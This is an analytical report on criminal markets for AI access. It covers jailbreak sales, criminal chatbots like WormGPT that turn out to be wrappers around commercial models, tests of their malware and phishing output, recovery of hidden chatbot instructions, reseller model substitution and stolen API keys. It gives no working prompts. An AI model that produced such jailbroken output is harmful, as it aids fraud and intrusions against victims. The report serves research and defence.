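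Guides and tutorials brought in about $2.6 million on the eight markets, over four times as much as stolen accounts. In theory, their price should have fallen towards zero, because any buyer could copy them. The average sale was worth roughly $46, compared with $8 for accounts, although a few expensive listings may have raised the average for guides. Many of the guides promised to teach people how to make money or run scams, and beginners may have bought them because they did not know what was available free. Jailbreak sellers could find similar customers. But a provider can block a jailbreak soon after it becomes popular, whereas a guide can stay useful for years, so these sales are only limited evidence that strangers would keep paying for jailbreaks.

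## What forum conversations show

Members of criminal forums also talk about AI goods. They ask where to find them, pass on rumours and complain about sellers who cheat. These conversations can show what buyers want and worry about. They are weaker evidence of how many people bought a product or did harm with it, because criminals who succeed have good reasons to keep quiet.

### How the researchers chose what to read

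Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole thread whenever a post matched. This gave them 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. The total is a poor measure of interest in AI, because a single matching word was enough to include a thread and "model" has many other meanings.

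The team read 3,203 of these threads, chosen in three ways. It drew 300 at random, spread across forums and dates. It drew another 300 from across 122 topics, which a program had identified by grouping similar texts, so that large topics would not dominate the sample. Finally, a small open-weight model labelled every thread by whether it dealt with "vibe coding", which means writing software by describing it to an AI in plain language. The model labelled 97.3 per cent of the threads "other", and the team read the remaining 2,603.

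About eight in ten of the threads the model picked were relevant, but they were mostly long, detailed discussions of vibe coding, because the researchers had told the model to find those. The other two samples contained much more common uses of AI that did not appear in the model's selection. Anyone who read only that selection would have mistaken a fairly small group of coding enthusiasts for typical forum members.

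The team later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 of them. The AI model had picked 548 of those 575, so the findings for 2026 depend almost entirely on the method that had proved misleading when used alone, and they deserve less confidence.

For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) worked with Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums. They queried Flare's AI search tool about how forum members discussed AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025, and it returned 12,707 threads. After reviewing AI-written summaries, they kept 163 threads from 21 forums, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 people.

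They left out threads about pornographic images, AI schemes for investing in cryptocurrency, and long lists of free AI tools. The investment schemes looked to them like traps for gullible criminals, so the sample excludes some of the fraud that forum members commit against each other. Without the lists, it also excludes some of the free tools that compete with paid services.

Dupont and colleagues had no random sample, so they could not tell how much the search tool had skewed their results. But 73 of their 163 threads came from XSS and Exploit, which vet applicants or require an invitation, whereas Hughes and colleagues studied only forums that anyone can join.

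### Curiosity about criminal chatbots

Each new criminal chatbot excited members of the open forums, and many asked for free access. They posted chats about illegal subjects, usually in very general terms, and they speculated at length about the future of crime, but they rarely described using the chatbot for anything. Those who tried to get working code complained that they had to supply most of the expertise themselves, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with these tools. Interest fell from early 2024 as members turned to jailbreaking ordinary models.

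In the second quarter of 2024, people who said they were the developers of a heavily publicised chatbot explained why they had closed it. (Hughes and colleagues withhold its name.) They called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. They also said the chatbot ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anybody can download.

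Sellers who want the press to leave them alone have a reason to play down their product. Still, more critical forum members had been saying the same thing for some time. Until the developers had nothing left to sell, they did not admit to customers that something as good was available for free.

Dupont and colleagues counted the threads that mentioned each product. A thread could mention several.

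| Ordinary AI product | Threads, out of 61 | Criminal product | Threads, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32 | WormGPT | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | FraudGPT | 9 |
| Claude | 12 | DarkGPT | 8 |
| Grok | 11 | ChaosGPT, GhostGPT and SpamGPT | 3 each |

Another 21 criminal products came up only once or twice. WormGPT was still the best known, well over a year after its original seller announced its closure.

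In many of these mentions, members expressed doubt. One asked whether GhostGPT existed at all. Another had searched for DarkGPT without success after hearing that the versions on Google were scams, and was told that it sounded like marketing aimed at beginners. A third told people to avoid FraudGPT, MalGPT and WormGPT. The counts therefore show how well known these tools are much better than they show how much the tools are used.

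A well-known name also protects buyers less here than in a legal market. Ciancaglini and Sancho's Trend Micro report, *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, describes several Telegram channels and chatbots that use the WormGPT name and probably have nothing to do with the original. Klein and Leffler's argument about brands fails here because anyone can use the name, so a cheat keeps all the money from the fraud but bears only a fraction of the damage to the brand.

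Dupont and colleagues also saw products that looked unfinished, or that vanished from the forums after a few months because few people wanted them. When someone announced Nytheon AI in April 2025, a reader asked which model it used, compared the announcement to an advertisement for "vaporware" (software that exists only in its publicity), and reported that the site seemed to be down. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, a summary of the study, mentions both disputes over quality and short-lived services.

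These disappearances are hard to interpret because a service may close when the seller runs off with subscribers' money, when too few people subscribe, or when an AI provider cuts it off. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes many of the brand names as disposable and says that sellers change them to rebuild credibility after a service fails. If so, even a seller who cheated no one has a reason to start again under a new name, as a cheat would.

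### The short life of jailbreaks

Forum members had some early success jailbreaking the main commercial chatbots, but Hughes and colleagues found that frustration was widespread after late 2024. Jailbreaks had become hard to find, and most worked for only a few days or a week. Some members preferred DeepSeek, which they considered less restricted. Others shared jailbreaks for open-weight models run on their own computers. These jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the model, but members found the models slower and less capable. Jailbreaking was still a major concern in 2026, and the methods had become more elaborate.

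Nobody measured how long these jailbreaks lasted, so the estimate of a few days or a week relies on users' complaints. Private jailbreaks may last longer because the provider's staff can also see public ones. But a stranger is unlikely to get hold of a private one, so the complaints are a reasonable guide to what most buyers could expect.

Because jailbreaks stop working so quickly, a seller who charges by the month is promising to keep finding new ones. If each lasts a week, a customer needs about four a month. Finding them costs about the same for one customer as for a thousand. If the work costs $200 a week, a service charging $30 a month spends about $800 a month, whether it takes in $600 from 20 customers or $6,000 from 200. The provider may notice a jailbreak sooner when more customers use it, but size is still a large advantage.

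This may explain a change that Ciancaglini and Sancho describe. They say new short-lived brands used to appear almost weekly, but by the end of 2025 the market had begun to settle around a handful of established services, most of which sold continuing access to jailbroken commercial models. They give no customer numbers or closure rates. In June 2026, Rapid7 still called the market volatile and described many small brands as "scam-of-the-month" services. Both descriptions could be accurate if a few services last while dozens of others come and go, but neither source published the counts needed to confirm this.

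Someone with a rare jailbreak may also be able to sell it legally. When a member of Exploit asked for help with a Claude jailbreak in May 2025, another replied that Claude's developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one. This is hearsay, and the member who replied was unsure whether the offer covered that kind of method. If it did, few forum customers could match the price.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards work in the sense that they add enough cost and annoyance to discourage large-scale misuse by beginners. The complaints support this fairly well for casual users. They are much weaker evidence about people skilled enough to find their own jailbreaks, who have no need to complain on a forum.

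### Fake access to Claude

In early 2026, forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, as ordinary programmers did. The open forums already had a lively trade in chatbot accounts and ways to get around bans, partly because users kept reaching their usage limits and wanted cheap premium accounts. In the first half of the year, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams, as did forum members. Most of the scams offered fake access to Claude or fake upgrades to its "Max" subscription.

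Scammers advertise what people want to buy, so the change in their offers suggests that demand had moved from special criminal chatbots to ordinary commercial models. Steep discounts were normal in this trade, so they would not have put buyers off. In June 2025, for example, a seller on Exploit asked $80 for Google accounts with an AI subscription that normally cost $250 a month.

A login is easy to test, so sellers of fake access can cheat only buyers who pay first. The spread of these scams suggests that many sellers expected some buyers to skip escrow, perhaps because the purchase was small or the buyer was new to the forum. But Hughes and colleagues did not count the scams or the victims, and a well-known scam may fool very few people.

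AI has also made it easier to look like an established member. Hughes and colleagues found people using chatbots to write low-quality posts to build their reputation, often long explanations of basic security ideas. PsychForum required newcomers to write 50 posts, which a chatbot could now do in minutes. Other members often spotted and resented these posts, but a forum that relies on post counts has still lost some of its protection, unlike one that requires a cash deposit.

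Some buyers do not seem to insist on a track record. *AI in the underground*, an account of forum posts from early 2026 by the security company Sophos, describes two sellers of AI access who were new to the forums and quickly attracted interest and endorsements. These endorsements are weak evidence, like most vouching on hacking forums.

### Who else reads the prompts?

A customer of a hosted model sends the operator everything they type, which may include victims' names, stolen files or plans for a crime. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, experienced members assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and they advised others to remove identifying details from their prompts. They were just as wary of criminal services, which might be honeypots (traps run by police or researchers) or contain a hidden backdoor that let the seller steal from customers. One member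 pointed out that the seller of an AI phone-calling tool could let customers deceive victims and then collect the stolen passwords too.

Help Net Security's summary adds that buyers worried about sellers keeping logs of their prompts. It is unclear how widespread this fear was. Security concerns of all kinds, including those about ChatGPT, made up 3.2 per cent of the items that Dupont and colleagues coded. Their published percentages fit a total of about 250 items, so probably about eight were security concerns.

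Buyers have good reason to fear that resellers will read or sell their prompts. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a reseller whose operator can see every customer's prompts. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese resellers have harvested prompts and answers to sell as training data for other models.

According to Rapid7, some criminal services advertise privacy or reduced logging. Customers cannot check these claims and may never find out if they are false. Good reviews do not help, because a customer can be satisfied with a service that records everything. An operator who profits from the records has a reason to provide fast, reliable access so that customers keep using the service. Hansa's users had a similar problem in 2017, when the police were running the market that seemed safest.

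Careful criminals can avoid the risk by running an open-weight model on their own computers, and some forum members gave privacy as a reason for doing so. Customers who keep paying for hosted services may therefore be less experienced on average, or may not be doing anything they need to hide. This is a guess, since neither study followed individual buyers, but it is a reason not to treat every customer as a serious offender.

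Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could exploit this distrust. They could spread stories about criminals whom AI tools had exposed, or flood the forums with bogus products until buyers stopped trusting the real ones. This would deliberately create Akerlof's market for lemons. It would also make forums harder to study, because researchers counting scams would also count police decoys. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that some of the posts in their sample may already come from undercover analysts.

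### Comparing the studies with security companies' reports

In both studies, forum members preferred ordinary commercial models, put a lot of effort into jailbreaking them, and distrusted products sold specifically for crime. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025.

Two studies of forum conversations disagree about what was for sale. Dupont and colleagues describe an emerging market with varied products and services. Hughes and colleagues found no serious hacking tools for sale that made meaningful use of AI, and no market for AI services that would run servers, manage networks of infected computers or cash out stolen money.

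Some of this difference arises because Dupont and colleagues searched for criminal uses of AI and discarded almost everything else, which would make any market look busier in their sample. But some of it is probably real. Customers were looking for expert help as well as software. On Exploit in May 2025, a seller advertised an AI phone caller that could talk to victims in several languages and promised to configure it for each customer. On Dread, a buyer offered $120 an hour, to be held in escrow by a third party, for help setting up a model that would answer illegal questions.

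Security companies describe a more advanced trade. Google wrote in November 2025 that the underground marketplace for AI tools had "matured", and its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a continuing move towards "industrial-scale" use by attackers. From January 2026, Sophos noticed more offers to hire or work with AI specialists. It also found plenty of scepticism, and it had not checked many of the sellers' claims.

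Unlike forum researchers, Google can see misuse of its Gemini models and evidence from break-ins. But its investigators mostly see criminals who got far enough to attract attention, whereas forums include many people who tried something and gave up. The two kinds of evidence can therefore differ widely and both be right. Still, words like "matured" are hard to test without counts of sellers or sales.

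### Would real gains have been visible?

By the end of 2025, the open forums had no secondary market in AI tools, adaptations and help for the technical side of cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that AI was not giving ordinary cybercriminals a real advantage, because they would expect such a market to form if it were. When earlier hacking tools were hard to use, people began selling help with running them, and that trade later developed into the sale of complete services. Forum members with a working method would also have reason to show it off, because it would bring them status and customers.

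Forum members did find some uses for AI. They sold fake nude images of real women and shared ways to mass-produce blogs for advertising money. These examples support the argument because they show that the researchers could detect successful uses of AI when members discussed them.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see invitation-only groups or private conversations, and that some of the trade may have moved to Telegram and Discord. They argue that the forums are still large, active markets, and that useful methods from elsewhere would probably have spread to them.

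How much the lack of a visible market counts against real gains depends on how likely such gains were to produce one. Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that the gains are real. If real gains would produce a visible market 80 per cent of the time, and hype alone would do so 20 per cent of the time, finding no market lowers that chance to 20 per cent. But if successful criminals mostly keep to closed groups, real gains might produce a visible market only 30 per cent of the time. With the figure for hype unchanged, finding no market then lowers the chance only to 47 per cent.

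Members of the vetted forums in Dupont and colleagues' sample were sceptical too, which supports Hughes and colleagues, but some of them were selling the kind of automated service that the open forums lacked. This evidence is limited because security companies watch even the vetted forums, and neither study would detect a small group of regular trading partners.

A falling number of posts is not by itself evidence of failure. Discussion of writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods worked and people no longer needed advice. They can defend reading this case differently from that of criminal chatbots, because members had shared successful methods for writing articles before they went quiet, but had never shared any for criminal chatbots.

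A more serious problem is that the researchers may have looked for the wrong secondary market. If an ordinary Claude account is the most useful tool for a criminal, criminals should be trading Claude accounts, and Hughes and colleagues found an active market in them. That does not prove the buyers gained much, since criminal chatbots also sold for a while with little sign of success. But the lack of special criminal tools is weak evidence that AI is of little use to criminals.

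Later events have also weakened the argument. The abstract of the earlier, peer-reviewed version by Hughes and colleagues said that criminals were not widely using AI as a "skill multiplier" for cybercrime-specific coding. The version with data from 2026 drops this claim and reports that forum members have widely adopted vibe coding and now advertise and request AI "skills", though only those who were already skilled use vibe coding effectively.

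By autumn 2026, more specialised products were on sale. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos found a subscription service whose seller offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool, run on stolen API keys, for sale on criminal forums. Bitsight also measured a 67 per cent rise in talk about AI agents, although talk was also plentiful in 2023, when the products were poor. *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work* (Holmes) covers real use rather than advertising, describing hackers who automated attacks on banks with Claude and Grok.

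The argument from silence is therefore most reliable for beginners on open forums up to the end of 2025, few of whom seem to have gained much from criminal chatbots. It is much less reliable for skilled groups and for the resale of ordinary models outside the forums. Okta found that Chinese-language offers of AI access appeared to outnumber those from English-language criminals and to be on a much larger scale. Many are on messaging services and public websites, where customers looking for a cheaper subscription have little reason to discuss crime.

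## What paying customers received

Forum members often doubted that criminal chatbots were worth the money, but few described what they had bought. Researchers have gathered more direct evidence by buying products, comparing them with official versions, and examining leaked source code. They have studied only a few products this way, and most of the early ones no longer work.

### Buying criminal chatbots in 2023

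Lin and colleagues counted 212 malicious AI services in 2023, but only 14 were for sale in underground venues. The other 198 were chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public platforms where users can add their own instructions to an existing model and share the result.

To find these 198, the researchers searched the platforms for terms from criminal advertisements and used a program to pick out suspicious chatbots. They then asked each one for malicious code, phishing emails (which trick people into revealing passwords or sending money) and fake websites. They sent each request three times and counted any chatbot that gave at least one usable answer, so the total includes chatbots that refused most requests.

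Eight of the 14 underground services charged by the month and two by the message. The other four charged once, two of them only ten forum tokens. All three sellers who took the researchers' money and sent nothing charged by the month, so short subscriptions did not keep out rippers, even though in theory they are the better arrangement for hosted models.

The researchers paid for ten products and received seven. With so few orders, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 per cent. Ordinary customers may have fared worse, because two of the three missing orders were for WormGPT and FraudGPT, the best-known brands. Both websites promised to email access automatically after a cryptocurrency payment, so customers had to pay before they saw anything. The researchers do not mention any refunds.

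The researchers obtained working copies of all three services that offered free samples, compared with six of the other 11. This fits the idea that a seller with a real product can safely let buyers try it, though the numbers are small. However, a sample did not guarantee quality, since XXXGPT offered one and was the worst of the nine products at writing malicious code.

### What was inside

Six of the nine products ran on OpenAI's commercial models, one ran on an uncensored model that anyone could download, and two were jailbreak prompts. None contained a model that its seller had built for crime. The sellers of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT supplied only a program that sent requests, without added instructions, to older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. Lin and colleagues class these models as uncensored because they did not filter their answers.

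The researchers identified most of these models from source code, web pages or network traffic. For DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, they trained a program on 15,114 answers from six candidate models to guess which model had produced a given answer. The program was 87 per cent accurate in testing. It always picked one of the six, even if the real model was not among them, but its guesses matched what the services disclosed about themselves.

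Across all 212 services, the researchers found eight underlying models. Of the 198 free chatbots, 174 used GPT-3.5, and the rest used GPT-4, two versions of Claude, or the uncensored open-weight model Pygmalion-13B. The other three models, two Davinci models and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, appeared only in paid products.

Some sellers of wrappers did not hide the underlying model. DarkGPT's chat window displayed the name Davinci-003, and buyers of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT could find the model's name in the code.

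### How well the products worked

The researchers tested the nine products with 31 requests, sending each request three times. Code had to compile and escape detection by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Emails had to be easy to read and pass a spam filter. Websites had to work in a browser and escape detection by VirusTotal. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed every check.

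| Product | Price in 2023 | Based on | Code | Emails | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67 | 25 | 100 |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63 | 13 | 33 |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 52 | 27 | 13 |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52 | 67 | 13 |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 22 | 0 | 13 |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21 | 13 | 0 |
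| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19 | 0 | 13 |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11 | 0 | 13 |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 0 | 27 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse at writing code than Evil-GPT, which cost a one-time fee of $10. Knowing the underlying model would not have helped a customer much either. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all used GPT-3.5, but their scores for code ranged from 5 to 67 per cent. The sellers' added instructions probably explain much of this difference.

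The scores for emails and websites are based on only five requests each, and they partly reflect how the checks worked. WolfGPT's emails averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the other products. WolfGPT may have scored well because its emails were short and so contained fewer of the words that the spam filter flags.

Passing the checks also did not mean that a customer could carry out an attack. The researchers asked the products for programs to exploit two known flaws in one piece of software. They received 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Nearly three-quarters of those 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. On a training site with deliberate weaknesses, seven of 39 programs succeeded. All seven came from BadGPT and XXXGPT, which had scored poorly in the main test.

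The products' phishing material was not very convincing. The researchers showed a mixture of real and fake emails and websites to 83 American adults, who recognised 78 per cent of the products' phishing emails and 69 per cent of ordinary phishing emails. For websites, the figures were 73 and 58 per cent. The participants could not see the sender's address or the web address, which people often use to spot a fake, so the comparison is a better test of the writing and design than of a complete attack.

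The researchers also looked for the products' output in real attacks by comparing their test results with 71 phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing pages. They found nothing similar enough to suggest a common source. This is weak evidence that nobody used the products, because different requests would have produced different text.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Current models write far better code and emails than GPT-3.5 did, so a wrapper around one of them could be much more useful to a criminal.

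### Paid products and free ones

Many customers could have done as well without paying. Code from the free chatbots on Poe passed every check 25 per cent of the time on average, and five of the nine paid products did worse. This comparison slightly favors the free chatbots because the researchers included only those that gave at least one usable answer. The paid products did better at phishing emails, averaging 16 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on Poe.

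The free chatbots may also have had many users. On FlowGPT, the malicious chatbots averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for 100 popular chatbots of other kinds. However, a few very popular malicious chatbots could account for most of their uses, and one person could have used a chatbot many times.

On these platforms, hiding a jailbreak inside a service did not protect it well from copying. Lin and colleagues got 54 of 55 free chatbots to reveal instructions that their creators had concealed. They also recovered part of EscapeGPT's instructions, which resembled a jailbreak that was already public. Its customers were therefore paying $64.98 a month partly for something they could have found themselves, though they may have valued not having to search for it.

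### Reviews and revenue

Four of the products, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT, kept receiving good reviews on the sites that advertised them. All except FreedomGPT were among the four best at writing code, so the reviews seem to have been somewhat informative. But most of the 25 advertisements had no feedback.

The sales pages were much less useful as warnings. None contained a report of a scam, although forum members complained about WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD in other threads, which a new customer would have had to search for. Someone who had paid through a seller's own website may have had no obvious way to leave a rating on a market.

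Advertisements also outlasted the products. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 were still online, but only four of the nine products worked. Three of the other five had stopped working in January, when OpenAI retired the Davinci models. Someone who bought WolfGPT for $150 at its release in July 2023 got less than six months' use, while a DarkGPT customer would have lost at most a few unused messages. WormGPT's online shop was still accessible in June 2024, months after the seller had announced its closure.

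Lin and colleagues estimated WormGPT's revenue from two cryptocurrency addresses that received 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Their total of $28,325 is probably too high. They value 0.24 bitcoin at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, although bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 at the time. At that summer's prices, the bitcoin and ether they list were worth around $11,000. That is closer to the total for 84 payments at the subscription price of €109, which would be about $10,000.

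WormGPT may have used other addresses, so even the corrected figure is not a reliable total. The figure also measures payments, not how many buyers received a working product. The researchers paid for WormGPT and received nothing, and several forum members said the same had happened to them, so some of its revenue came from people who never got a chatbot they could misuse.

### An ordinary model in disguise

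After a leak from one service in 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies examined the service's source code for *AI and Cybersecurity 2027*, a study with ITMO University. The service had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid, according to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026).

The service ran on an open-weight model from Mistral, a French AI company, with hidden instructions to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. The advertisements promised that it could scan computers for openings and write viruses that change their own code to avoid detection, but neither feature existed. Коммерсантъ says the service retold publicly available articles about cybersecurity.

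Telling a model to act as if it has no restrictions does not remove its restrictions, and may change the tone of its answers more than their content. A customer who asked a general question about hacking could have received a confident, informative reply and believed that the product was special. Trying the advertised features would have quickly shown that it was not, but customers could try them only after paying.

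Source code is stronger evidence than a guess based on a model's answers, because it shows both the model and the seller's instructions. Positive Technologies sells security products and may gain from alarm, but this finding makes the threat look smaller, so exaggeration is less of a concern. The finding's main weakness is that it covers a single unnamed service. Prices for products of this kind ranged from $60 to $700, but the price of this one is unclear.

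The user numbers are also hard to interpret. Fewer than 5 per cent of registered users had paid. The others may have been curious, distrusted the seller, or tried the service and found it useless. Some were probably researchers, and one person could have registered several times. Two hundred users did pay, but that figure doesn't indicate how many of them renewed, complained or committed a crime.

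Buyers protected themselves fairly well if most people left because they recognised a poor product. But most may never have intended to pay, in which case the numbers are weak evidence about trust. Records of what users did before and after payment could help distinguish these explanations. If many customers logged in only once after paying, that would suggest disappointment, while regular use for several months would suggest that the retold articles were good enough.

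Later products may be better. The subscription that Sophos found on a hacking forum in 2026 was also supposed to replace jailbreaking, but a customer would have had the same difficulty checking which model it used. An uncensored model and a well-disguised ordinary one can look alike until the customer makes a request that only the uncensored one will answer.

### Comparing resellers with official services

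Claims about a reseller API are easier to check because the model it is supposed to provide is also available elsewhere for comparison. Zhang and colleagues looked for resellers in the published code of AI research papers from two 2024 conferences. Among 92 projects that used commercial models, 21 sent requests to a reseller. The researchers then searched other code for the same resellers and eventually found 17 services, used in 187 papers. Many of the papers' authors worked in China, and these customers mostly wanted access, not help with crime.

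Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular resellers, which they called A, E and H. They tried the same eight models from each, making 24 connections, and sent the same questions to the official services.

To identify the models, they asked a set of questions, compared the answers with those of 60 known models, and took the closest match as the likely identity. They tested this method on six connections of their own, three using the claimed model and three using a substitute. It was right 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged a genuine connection 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 genuine connections would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the 11 failures.

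Those 11 failures were not all attempts to save money, as the table shows.

| Apparent substitute | Connections | Models claimed and apparently supplied |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model, or one without extended reasoning | 6 | GPT-5 replaced by GLM-4-9B (twice); GPT-4o-mini by Qwen2.5-7B; DeepSeek-Chat by Gemma-2-9B; DeepSeek-Reasoner by DeepSeek-Chat (twice) |
| A larger or newer model | 4 | GPT-4o-mini replaced by GPT-4o; GPT-5-mini by GPT-5; Gemini 2.0 Flash by Gemini 2.5 Flash (twice) |
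| An older version of the same model | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat replaced by a V3 release from March 2025 |

A quarter of the connections therefore appeared to supply a clearly weaker model. A reseller has no obvious reason to secretly provide a better one, so some of the other mismatches may be errors in telling closely related models apart. Resellers may also send requests to whichever account is available. If the accounts are stolen or shared, a larger model may cost them no more.

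Even the worst-looking substitutions are uncertain. Resellers A and E advertised GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet accuracy on competition mathematics fell by only about 2 to 8 percentage points, and a model that small should have done far worse. The method may have misidentified a model that was missing from its list, or the resellers may have used different models at different times.

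Zhang and colleagues also tested statistically whether the resellers' answers followed the same pattern as the official ones. They found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons: 19 of 22 for reseller A, 14 of 22 for H and seven of 22 for E. The test can detect a change in settings as well as a change of model, so the results support the conclusion that customers often received something different, but they don't show which of the two had changed.

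### Registration, price and labels

Reseller H was the only one of the 17 with a verified registration as an internet provider in China, and its customers paid a company instead of an individual. It charged about 9 per cent more than the official price for most models, but four of its eight connections failed the identity check. Reseller E, run by an individual, charged nearly 30 per cent less than the official price for most models, and only two of its connections failed. Registration did not guarantee that customers got the right model, though three resellers are too few to show that it is useless.

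Across the 24 connections, price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost. Zhang and colleagues say this refutes the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful, but that conclusion is too strong for such a small sample. Reseller A charged seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the official price for GPT-5, and both connections failed.

Reseller E, which bought from more than 54 suppliers, was unusual in openly labelling some connections as degraded, unstable or of unknown origin. The researchers chose connections it labelled as official, which may be why E did best. Such labels let a reseller sell poor access cheaply without lying, and they give customers some reason to believe the better labels. But customers still rely on the reseller's word, and two of E's "official" connections failed.

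Some other resellers have begun using badges to claim that their models have passed verification. Unlike a result published by an independent tester, a badge that sellers award to themselves is as easy for a dishonest reseller to display as for an honest one.

### The right model can still disappoint

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers but performed badly. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, it scored 84 per cent through Google's official service and about 37 per cent through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have made the model reason less before answering, which would save money without changing its identity. The nearly identical scores could also mean that the resellers shared a supplier or a technical fault.

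A check of the model's identity would therefore have reassured customers who were getting much worse answers. A reseller can also cut off long texts or add hidden instructions while using the genuine model. Customers would need to test the quality of the answers as well as the model's identity, and repeat the tests because the reseller could change either later.

Resellers did not consistently give customers seeking harmful material a less restricted model. When the researchers tried known jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official service usually gave more harmful answers than the resellers did. In one test, it scored 0.90 on a scale of harmfulness, while the resellers scored about 0.67. In another test, on GPT-5-mini, one reseller scored twice as high as the official service, but both scores were low, at 0.04 and 0.02.

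### What ratings can and cannot detect

Customers usually cannot tell which model answered, so they give resellers good ratings for being fast and reliable, whether or not the resellers supply the advertised model.

A substituted model can be hard to notice. Reseller H seemed to provide Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in place of GPT-4o-mini. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two models separately, GPT-4o-mini answered 44.6 per cent of difficult science questions correctly and Qwen answered 42.9 per cent. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4 per cent and Qwen scored 3.3 per cent.

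By a standard statistical calculation, a customer would need to ask each model roughly 14,000 of the science questions, or roughly 100 of the mathematics problems, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Customers also seldom have an answer key. Those who use the service for everyday writing might never notice the substitution, while those with demanding technical work might notice within days.

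Ratings combine the opinions of both kinds of customer. If 90 per cent of customers were happy with the genuine model and 85 per cent with the substitute, a buyer would need nearly 700 honest ratings of each service to tell them apart reliably. A small reseller could easily close before it collected that many.

If the genuine model costs $8 for a certain amount of use and the substitute costs $1, a dishonest reseller can supply the substitute, charge $6 and still profit, while an honest competitor would lose money at that price. If their ratings are similar, the cheaper service will attract more customers. Honest resellers may then leave the market or start substituting too, as Akerlof's theory predicts.

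But the whole market need not collapse. Buyers in Akerlof's example care about quality they cannot see, whereas a fraudster who only needs a fluent email can judge the email without knowing which model wrote it. A deceptive wrapper can therefore keep its customers and good ratings for a long time.

Substitution can still make harder tasks fail, such as an attack on a well-protected computer system, which may depend on the advanced abilities the customer paid for but did not receive. Substitution therefore probably hinders ambitious buyers more than ordinary fraudsters.

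## Investigations of stolen and resold model access

A reseller's source of access largely determines how long it can supply a genuine model and at what price, but customers rarely know what that source is. Investigators have looked for it in decoy servers, victims' bills, court filings and the resellers' own advertisements. They have found plenty of theft, but also a lot of cheap access that was not stolen.

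### From stolen key to customer

The supply chain starts with the people who obtain access. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thieves collect API keys with malware and phishing, or find keys that developers have left in public files. Brokers also sell the logins of company developers, which are worth more than a single key because the buyer can use them to create new keys. Other people look for company AI servers without a password. Account suppliers open accounts in bulk with phone numbers and identity documents they buy from other specialists.

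Someone then has to test whether the access works and which models it reaches. A reseller pools the working keys and accounts behind one connection, tracks each customer's credit, and replaces accounts as they fail. SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* reports that 11 of the 17 resellers Zhang and colleagues identified did this with one of two free programs, both of which also have legitimate uses. Because the software is free and the keys may be too, starting a reselling business can cost very little.

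Some of a reseller's customers are sellers themselves. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes people who buy access wholesale and repackage it for shoppers on Taobao. Almost nobody runs the whole supply chain, and most participants never deal with one another directly, much as in older markets for stolen passwords. Access can also become part of another criminal product. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial APIs.

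Unit 42 has investigated cases in which a reseller's pool was using stolen credentials within minutes, and the victims' charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. In some cases it linked the fraudulent requests to sites running the pooling software. This is much better evidence that resellers use stolen keys than a low price is. But Unit 42 sees only the victims who ask for help, so it cannot tell what share of resold access is stolen.

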